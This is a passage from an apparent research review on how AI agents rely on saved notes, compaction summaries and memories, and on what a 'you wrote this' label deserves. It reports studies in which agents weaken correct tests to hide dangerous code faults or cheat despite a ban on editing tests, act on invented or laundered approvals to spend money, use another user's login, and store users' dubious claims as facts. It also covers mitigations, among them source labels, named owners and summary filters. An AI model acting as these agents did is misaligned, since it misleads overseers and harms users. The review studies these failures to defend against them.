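An agent can also turn its own past work into a rule. In a second experiment, the agent repaired a software test in each of ten sessions. The code had changed on purpose and was read-only, so updating the outdated test was the right repair. The agent then faced a case where the test was correct and the code was dangerously wrong, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights.

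With its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test in 82.3% of runs so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 0.8% with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory. For this model, condensing ten repairs into a procedure seems to have caused nearly all the harm. Sonnet 4.6 depended less on the note, making the same kind of change in 78.0% of runs with notes, 44.7% with transcripts and 11.0% with neither. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes a similar case in which an agent writes a health-check script for a user, saves the workflow, and exposes credentials when it follows its own note in a later session.

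A saved habit can even override an instruction in the current session. Liang and colleagues used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The system prompt forbade changing the tests. Notes from the ten repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. In one run, Opus first recognised that the task was unlike those in its notes. After a failed submission, it decided the case "matches my recurring-task pattern exactly" and edited the test.

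Fable 5 barely changed on ImpossibleBench, going from 18% to 19%, but notes did affect it in a third experiment, in which users described being hurt by feedback that had let errors through. With notes from those conversations, Fable 5 found flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without them. Requests for kindness had the opposite effect on models. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs with notes of such requests, compared with 21% without them.

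The experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does, because Liang and colleagues scripted the first sessions and chose later tasks that lay outside the scope of the request. Five of their six models also come from one company.

The study also doesn't estimate the effect of framing memory as the agent's own, because every note and transcript arrived in a user message headed "Your memory", and no version attributed the same note to another assistant. The heading was the same for both, so it can't explain why notes did more harm than transcripts, but it might have made both more persuasive. Putting them in a user message could also have given them a user's authority.

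### Which claims agents save

Users also tell agents things that are wrong. A sycophantic model agrees with them, and if it has memory, it can also write the claim down. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call the result persistent sycophancy. Their benchmark has 1,600 tasks, each with two chats. In the first, a user makes a dubious claim over five turns. In the second, the agent answers three questions the claim could be relevant to, with only the notes it chose to save from the first chat.

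One user, for instance, insists that throwing things away is never right and proposes keeping everything under a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this as the user's preference. In the next chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the method. The agent writes a guide that tells the clients to catalogue every item.

Mao and colleagues ran 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and varied the phrasing of each claim while keeping its content the same. The agents saved a claim far more often when the phrasing made it look settled. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims phrased as personal opinions, 57% of those phrased as repeatable procedures, and 74% of those the user presented as a signed note. OpenClaw saved 7% of the opinions and 77% of the procedures.

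When saving the claim, the agent gave it more authority than the user had in 38.8% of runs, for example by recording an opinion as a background fact. In 25.0% of runs, it left out that the claim came from the user.

A judge model scored whether the later answers relied on the claim. The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Part of this gap may be because an agent that already agrees with a claim is more likely to save it. Comparing runs of the same task narrows the gap only from 32.5 to 28.4 points, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

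An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives better evidence about the cause. In Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction against saving such claims reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. If each saved claim did as much harm as before, having fewer of them would explain only about 2 points of the 6-point drop in failures. The instruction may also have made the model more sceptical in general, and the notes it still wrote overstated the claim less often.

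Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified worked better than correcting the claim in conversation. On questions in the same field as the claim, the warning cut Hermes-Agent's failure rate from 36.3% to 27.8%. Asking the agent to correct the saved note cut it to 30.3%, and having the user retract the claim cut it to 33.6%. The warning did not change who had supposedly written the notes.

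### Approvals that nobody gave

A false belief about what a user has permitted can lead an agent to spend money. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems distinguish what a user decided from what somebody else suggested. They wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same statement came either from the user or from a source with no right to decide, such as an outside document. In some pairs, that source was the assistant, and the memory system could record its suggestion as the user's decision.

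The researchers combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least one statement as if it had more authority than its source. On average, this happened in 17.8% of cases. The remaining combination saved none of the statements. When given memories without their sources, agents took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases.

To fix this, Zhan and colleagues labelled each memory by its source. Under the policy they chose, only the user's own statements, not the assistant's, could authorise an action. In a complete system that assigned the labels automatically, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

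*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies permissions that change over time. In one case, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record happens to list the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model keeping the memory treats the category as permission, and a second model orders the refreshments.

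When one model updated a structured memory one step at a time, it created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, depending on the field of work. A second model, given the memory, acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the second model took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials. No model acted on a memory it had written, so familiarity with their own style can't explain why the models complied.

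Cerruti and colleagues also added the agent's log of its own actions to the history. The memory writers then created 171 permission records based only on those log lines, in effect turning a record that an agent had placed an order into permission to place orders. When the added lines had no content, the memory writers created 4 permission records.

Compaction summaries contain similar errors, though less often. Depending on the model, 0.1% to 1.3% of one set of summaries in Chu's study included an approval that the record did not support, and 1.2% to 2.4% included an unsupported restriction. In one run, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The summary included only the approval, and the resumed agent renamed the folder in two of four replays. Across two sets of replays, the agent took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs when the summaries contained false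 approvals, 7 of 120 when those approvals were removed, and 25 of 120 when a control edit was made instead. Chu combined the two sets only after seeing the results.

Many of the invented restrictions began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from an early set of tasks, the agent had wondered, before writing the summary, whether it might need approval. The system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from cut unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. The agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

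### Naming the person a memory belongs to

When one agent serves several people, it can also become unclear whose information a note holds. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this with logins in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps and users. The researchers gave an agent working for one user a memory in which another user's valid login had replaced the correct one. The agent could still look up the correct password, so it had no need to use the wrong one.

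The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other user's account.

| How the memory presents the login | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record with no name | 31 | 31 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 28 |
| Account of an earlier session, no name | 9 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Account of an earlier session for a named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

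The last two rows differ only in the names. Across all seven models and two sets of tasks, adding the names reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The names worked equally well when the usernames were phone numbers, so the models weren't just matching a name to a similar username. A general instruction to use only the current user's logins was much less effective, and misuse still occurred in 25 of 35 runs with Sonnet 5.

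So and colleagues never varied who wrote the note, as distinct from who owned the login, but one comparison comes fairly close. On a set of 30 tasks, they put the same records under either "Credentials recorded in my previous sessions" or "Notes from earlier sessions". Misuse fell from 16 runs under the first heading to 9 under the second for DeepSeek, but only from 14 to 13 for Sonnet 5. The second heading drops "my", but it also replaces "credentials" with "notes". In addition, "my" could refer to the user, because the heading follows text in the user's voice.

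The test setting was unusually dangerous. When agents searched a shared memory in the ordinary way, the results included someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps they needed, but DeepSeek never used one in 60 runs with notes that described earlier sessions. When the memory held only correct logins, notes that described earlier sessions and included names led to 3 to 5 fewer successes per model. Names also help only if they are correct. When the researchers wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet 5 did so in 19 of 35.

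### Removing summary entries that have no source

A harness can check where a line came from before the resumed agent reads it. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, built such a filter for compaction summaries and named it source-judged compaction. They first collected 29 summary prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. A model given one of these prompts must work out what to do next as well as what has happened.

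A judge model then checked whether each entry in 667 summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt had a source in the agent's tool outputs or the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers (such as names and numbers), 67.7% of open to-do items, and 86.1% of entries about what the user still wanted.

In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a particular summary entry, and 22 of those entries had no source. In one task, the user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log "except I did not meditate today". In the summary, this became a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the meditation line when it should have changed the answer to "no".

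The filter works in three steps each time the harness compacts the context:

1. The usual model writes the summary, and the harness splits it into entries.
2. The harness retrieves relevant tool outputs, and a separate judge model gives each entry a probability that it contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary.
3. The harness deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others word for word as they were.

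The entry about leaving out meditation scored 0.15, so the harness removed it. The agent went back to the user's request, which was still in its context, and got the task right in all three runs.

Min and Chen tested the filter on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| What the agent kept | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
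|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary as written | 64.3 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Filtered summary | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Full history | 78.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |

The gains run from 2.1 to 8.9 points. The smallest is two tasks out of 95, but the largest recovers more than half of the loss from compaction. When the model that wrote the summary also judged its sources, results were better than with the separate judge in one of the four settings and worse than with no filter in the other three. It removed a similar share of entries to the separate judge, so leniency towards its own work doesn't seem to explain the worse results. But it was less consistent, changing its verdict on 8.6% of entries when Min and Chen repeated the same requests, compared with 2.1% for the separate judge.

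Min and Chen found that 90.6% of unsupported entries, those without a source, were correct, almost the same as the 92.2% for supported ones. The filter can safely delete correct entries about the task because the user's request stays in view. In a harness like Chu's, where the request is kept only in the summary, the same filter could delete the agent's only copy of its instructions.

In a longer conversation, the filter would have to accept the user's earlier messages as a source, which Min and Chen have not tested. Even then, it would probably keep a note like the one that led Sonnet 4.6 to apply the payment settings, because the user had told the agent not to check. The judge looks for a source but doesn't assess whether the entry goes beyond it.

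## When "you wrote this" is true and how much weight it deserves

A filter like Min and Chen's can establish that a line has a source, but whether a harness is right to label the line "you wrote this" also depends on what "you" refers to. People rarely have this problem with their own old diaries, because one continuous life connects the writer to the reader, but a language model has no single equivalent of that connection.

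### Four meanings of "you"

The word "you" could refer to the assistant in this conversation, in which case its own writing is whatever it produced earlier in the conversation. It could also refer to the model's weights, the numbers set by training and shared by every running copy of the model, or to a character that a developer assigns, such as Letta's Sam. Or the label could mean only that the agent has read the text and approves of it.

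| Text | Same conversation | Same weights | Same character | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction summary by the same model | True | True | True if the character is unchanged | Only if the agent reviewed it |
| Compaction summary by a different model, after the user switches models | True | False | True if both models play the character | Only if the agent reviewed it |
| Persona written by the developer | False | False | True only as fiction | Possible after a review |
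| Agent's file, later edited by a user | True of some lines, if the file dates from this conversation | True of the lines the user left alone | True of the same lines | Only if the agent reviewed the edits |

The conversation is the most informative of the four because it gives some idea of what the writer had seen. If the agent wrote the login note earlier in this conversation, it probably had the error messages in view. A note that the agent saved in a separate session last Tuesday is not its own in this sense, even if the model has not changed since.

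Shared weights are a poor test of whether an agent wrote a note. A popular model works for thousands of unrelated customers at once, and a note from any of those sessions would count as the agent's own. An agent's progress file would also stop being its own whenever the provider updated the model. Even a label that is true by this test can mislead, as in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, where the models had written the arguments only because they were instructed to.

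When a model is assigned a character, its authorship can be partly fictional. A developer who writes "I am a helpful assistant named Sam" is like a novelist writing a character's diary. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, is a less clear-cut case because it lists "several Claude models" among its authors. A Claude model trained later could truthfully read that Claude helped write it, although only the name and the character would connect that model to the earlier ones. The document has its standing because Anthropic treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, not because Claude helped write it.

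An agent can make almost any text its own by approving it, including a persona or a user's edit, as a manager takes responsibility for a letter by signing it. But approving a text isn't the same as writing it, so "you reviewed this and kept it" would be a more accurate label. The approval also deserves only as much weight as the review behind it. An agent that has only the three lines of the login note can judge little beyond whether they sound plausible.

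An edited file is the hardest case for any single label. Suppose a user opens the login note and changes "Suspected cause" to "Cause". The agent still wrote most of the note, but the user removed the doubt. The user may have had good grounds for this, or may just have been tidying up. A harness could avoid the problem by showing the agent which model wrote the note, in which session, with access to which files, and who has edited which line since. The resumed agent could then decide how far to rely on each line without first deciding whether it was the writer.

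### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking of message roles as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. A model's own earlier text has no authority under this ranking. OpenAI's 2025 Spec also warns the model against letting lower-ranked text, "including its own previous messages", affect how it interprets higher-level principles. For example, an agent that once wrote "skipping the tests is fine here" could not use that line to justify reading a developer's rule about tests more loosely.

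Under the same version, the model should lean towards asking the user before it takes any potentially costly action on instructions of unclear origin. This suits an unsigned note, or one whose label the agent has reason to doubt. Mowshowitz points out that in the October 2026 revision, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside.

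The revision also treats memories as evidence of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick adds that the model should weigh a memory's usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misread or meant for a different audience. It should not turn a request made in one setting into a lasting preference unless the user says so, the error Liang and colleagues found in most of their notes about permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

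OpenAI also wants the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly, and not to claim that something has been saved or forgotten when it doesn't know. By the same standard, a resumed agent whose only evidence is a label should report the label ("the file is marked as mine") rather than say "I wrote that".

A ranking of instructions helps decide whom to obey, but it doesn't show whether a note like "the session expiry is stored in local time" is correct, because that is a claim about the code. Tool output has no authority under OpenAI's rules, yet the output of a failed test is better evidence about the login bug than a system message.

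Anthropic's approach depends more on who could have altered the text. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to make the memories and instructions it writes for itself clear and respectful, with any approvals easy to verify. It also asks Claude to trust what it reads only as much as the channel's security warrants. A channel that only Claude can write to is usually safer than one that users or operators can also write to, but Claude should never assume a channel is fully secure. If another agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved.

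Under this guidance, the memory tool's phrase "your memory directory" deserves little weight, because the developer's application controls the storage. If the login note had a fourth line, "user approved deploying without tests", Claude should treat it as a report of an approval and look for the original approval before deploying. Anthropic, like OpenAI, acknowledges that its models may not behave as intended.

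### Whether a note can be a memory

The first line of the login note states a belief without the grounds for it. People often remember what they believe but not the evidence that first convinced them, and philosophers disagree about what makes such beliefs reasonable.

One answer is that remembering is like reading one's own diary, in that memory provides evidence of what one used to think, which is evidence of what is true. Barnett (2015), in *Is memory merely testimony from one's former self?*, calls this the "diary model" and rejects it. In Barnett's example, a detective studies the clues, concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder, and later tells the chief of police, having forgotten the clues. Barnett leaves open whether the clues supported the conclusion and what the chief thinks of the detective's abilities.

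Those two details matter to different people. The chief has to form a new belief and needs some reason to trust the detective. The detective already believes that Plum did it and continues to believe it without reasoning, "I am usually right, so it was probably Plum." Barnett thinks this difference in psychological role leads to a difference in justification. If the clues were poor, the detective's belief was unreasonable from the start, and forgetting them does not make it reasonable.

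A resumed agent seems to be in the chief's position, even when the same model wrote the note. Before reading the note, it had no particular tendency to blame time zones. It gets that belief from the text, so on Barnett's view the note counts as a diary whatever the harness calls it, and the agent needs some reason to think the writer reliable. "You wrote this" could provide such a reason if the agent knows something about its own record, but it could not remove the need for one.

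One can still argue that the note is a memory. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook. He always carries it, consults it easily and automatically believes what he reads in it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes its contents even before he looks them up. A block that the harness loads into every prompt is at least as available as Otto's notebook. But the comparison also depends on automatic belief, and whether an agent should believe its notes automatically is in dispute. A developer could train an agent to do so, which would make the notes more like memories but no more accurate.

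Even then, a labelled note could be right about what was done and wrong about who did it. Shoemaker (1970) observed that memory doesn't allow this error. People can misremember an incident, he noted, but they can't have a full and accurate memory of shouting and be mistaken only about whether they were the one who shouted. In a note, every word of "I restarted the server at noon" may be accurate while the heading above it names the wrong agent, so the heading needs its own evidence.

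The strongest rival to the diary model comes from Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993), which argues that memory keeps an earlier result available together with whatever justification it had. On this view, when someone working through a long proof relies at line 40 on a result from line 12, memory adds no premise to the proof. If the diary model were right, the proof would need the extra premise "I remember having proved line 12", and every long proof would rest partly on a claim about the mathematician's past.

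Burge's view seems to allow an agent to remain justified in a belief after losing its reasons for it. If the earlier run had compared a stored expiry time with the server's clock and seen the mismatch, the resumed agent might still be justified in blaming time zones, although it could no longer say why. But if the earlier run was guessing, it had no justification to pass on.

However, Burge extends the argument to what other people say. On his view, a person may accept something intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. In *Preserving Reasons*, Longworth (2021) defends the related view that an audience that accepts what a speaker says can come to believe it for the speaker's own reasons. If that is right, another model's handoff can pass on justification just as well as the agent's own note can.

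Barnett and Burge disagree, but neither view gives the label "you wrote this" much weight. Barnett holds that a note is not a memory, and naming the reader as its author doesn't make it one. On Burge's view, testimony can preserve justification as memory does, so the agent doesn't need the note to be its own. The label would matter a great deal only to someone who held that memory preserves justification, that testimony never does, and that a file can be a memory.

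Burge's principle covers only what a writer presents as true, and the writer of the login note presented the time zone as a suspicion. The resumed agent is therefore entitled to believe that an earlier run suspected the time zone. If a later edit has removed the word "suspected", the agent will seem entitled to a conclusion that no run reached.

### Whether a plan outlives its reasons

The planned fix in the note's second line raises a different problem, because a plan is a commitment to act and can't be true or false. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the standard defence of sticking to plans. Bratman argues that people have limited time and attention, so they decide some matters in advance and treat them as settled. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday can go on to book a hotel and arrange meetings, which would be impossible if they reconsidered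 the trip every morning.

Bratman defends the habit of leaving plans alone unless something relevant changes. If that habit serves an agent well over time, it is reasonable for the agent to follow it in a particular case, and so to act on the plan without working everything out again. Bratman does not claim that deciding to do something creates a new reason to do it. That would be a kind of bootstrapping, in which anyone could make a foolish plan sensible just by adopting it.

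Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) gives the past even less weight. It argues that what a person should think at a given moment depends only on their state at that moment, and that beliefs about one's own past attitudes should play the same role as beliefs about other people's. On this view, a resumed agent should give "I planned to convert the expiry to UTC" exactly the weight it would give the same plan from an equally well-informed stranger.

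The two views disagree when two fixes are equally good. Suppose the agent could convert the expiry to UTC or convert the server's clock reading to local time, and the note records a choice of UTC. On Bratman's view, the agent should treat the matter as settled and carry out the choice. On Hedden's, the earlier choice is not itself a reason to use UTC, though there may well be present reasons to, such as other files already using UTC or the edit being half finished. A defender of Bratman would worry about an agent that switched fixes after every compaction and never finished either. Hedden could reply that the agent can see each time that switching would waste work, which is a present reason not to switch.

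Both Bratman's and Hedden's approaches work less well when the agent has the plan without the reasoning. Bratman's habit works only if the agent notices when something relevant has changed, and without the reasons it may not know what is relevant. Suppose the whole diagnosis rested on one log entry, and the user later mentions that the logging was faulty. An agent that knew about the entry would reopen the question, but one with only the three lines would carry on. Hedden's approach would have the agent assess the plan on its present evidence, which is less than the writer had.

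Adding two sentences to the note would help on either view: "Based on one log entry. Reconsider if a user in London reports the same fault." With a server on New York time, a London user, whose clock matches UTC for half the year, may or may not be affected. The agent in the earlier run would know which reports counted against its theory, and recording this would save the resumed agent from guessing.

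### When a check pays for itself

How much an agent should trust a note in practice depends less on these disputes than on some arithmetic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the planned fix is wrong, that acting on a wrong fix wastes 60 minutes, and that a 4-minute check would reveal the mistake. The expected loss from going ahead without checking is

0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes.

Since 6 exceeds 4, the check pays, with an average saving of 2 minutes. More generally, if *p* is the chance of an error, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of a check that always works, checking pays when

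*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*.

Here the break-even point is 4/60, or about 6.7%. Who wrote the note matters only if it lowers the 10% chance of an error below 6.7%. An agent that put the chance of an error at 8% for its own notes and 15% for another model's should check both. If its own notes were wrong only 5% of the time, the expected loss would be 3 minutes and it could reasonably skip checking them.

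Whether a memory is labeled as the reader's own or another agent's is a crude guide to how likely it is to contain an error. In Ganz and colleagues' handoffs, "a previous agent" was sometimes a weaker model than the reader and sometimes a stronger one, so the same label should have raised the estimated chance of an error in some runs and lowered it in others. The name of the model that wrote the memory and the evidence it had seen would be far more useful.

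Authorship can matter again if the check is unreliable. If it catches only a share *d* of errors, the condition becomes *d* × *p* × *L* > *c*. With the numbers above, a 4-minute check is worthwhile only if it catches more than two-thirds of errors. A check in which the same model rereads its own diagnosis may well fall short, because the model is likely to repeat its mistake. Comparing a stored expiry with the server's clock doesn't have this weakness, whoever wrote the note.

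The size of the loss usually matters more than either. If a wrong fix would log out every customer and take ten hours to repair, the break-even point drops to about a 0.7% chance that the note is wrong, and few notes are that reliable, whoever wrote them. The invoice example in OpenAI's Spec follows the same logic, since a payment to the wrong account is hard to recover and asking the user takes little effort.

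One objection is that an agent that keeps checking loses the benefit of having planned. In a plan with ten steps, each with the same 10% risk of a 60-minute loss, acting on every step unchecked loses 60 minutes on average. Checking each step once takes 40 minutes, which saves 20. But a long task may involve several compactions. If the agent checks all ten steps again after the next one, it spends another 40 minutes on steps that have already passed, leaving it 20 minutes worse off than if it had never checked. After six rounds of checking, it is 180 minutes worse off.

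Recording each check in the note would avoid most of the repetition, although "checked at 14:05" is itself an inherited claim that the agent could in principle check too. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed a design for software agents that could limit such rechecking. The agent normally ignores options that conflict with its current plan, but a separate mechanism reopens the plan when certain events occur. In the login repair, a failed test or a changed file could be such an event.

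For the ten-step plan, someone who sides with Hedden could correctly say that the arithmetic already covers all this, because the formula includes the 4 minutes and a repeated check fails the test by itself. But estimating *p*, *L* and *c* also takes time, so an agent needs some policy about when to do the calculation, or it would have the same problem with calculating before every action.

How often the policy should reopen a plan depends on how fast the environment changes. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simulated grid on which holes worth points appeared and vanished. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. The bold agents scored better when the grid changed slowly, because they spent less time thinking, but the cautious agents overtook them when it changed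 fast. This suggests that an agent resuming the login repair after a few seconds of compaction, with nobody else editing the code, can be fairly bold about steps it has already checked. An agent that opens the same note a week later, after colleagues have changed session.py, should recheck those steps, even if it wrote the whole note itself.
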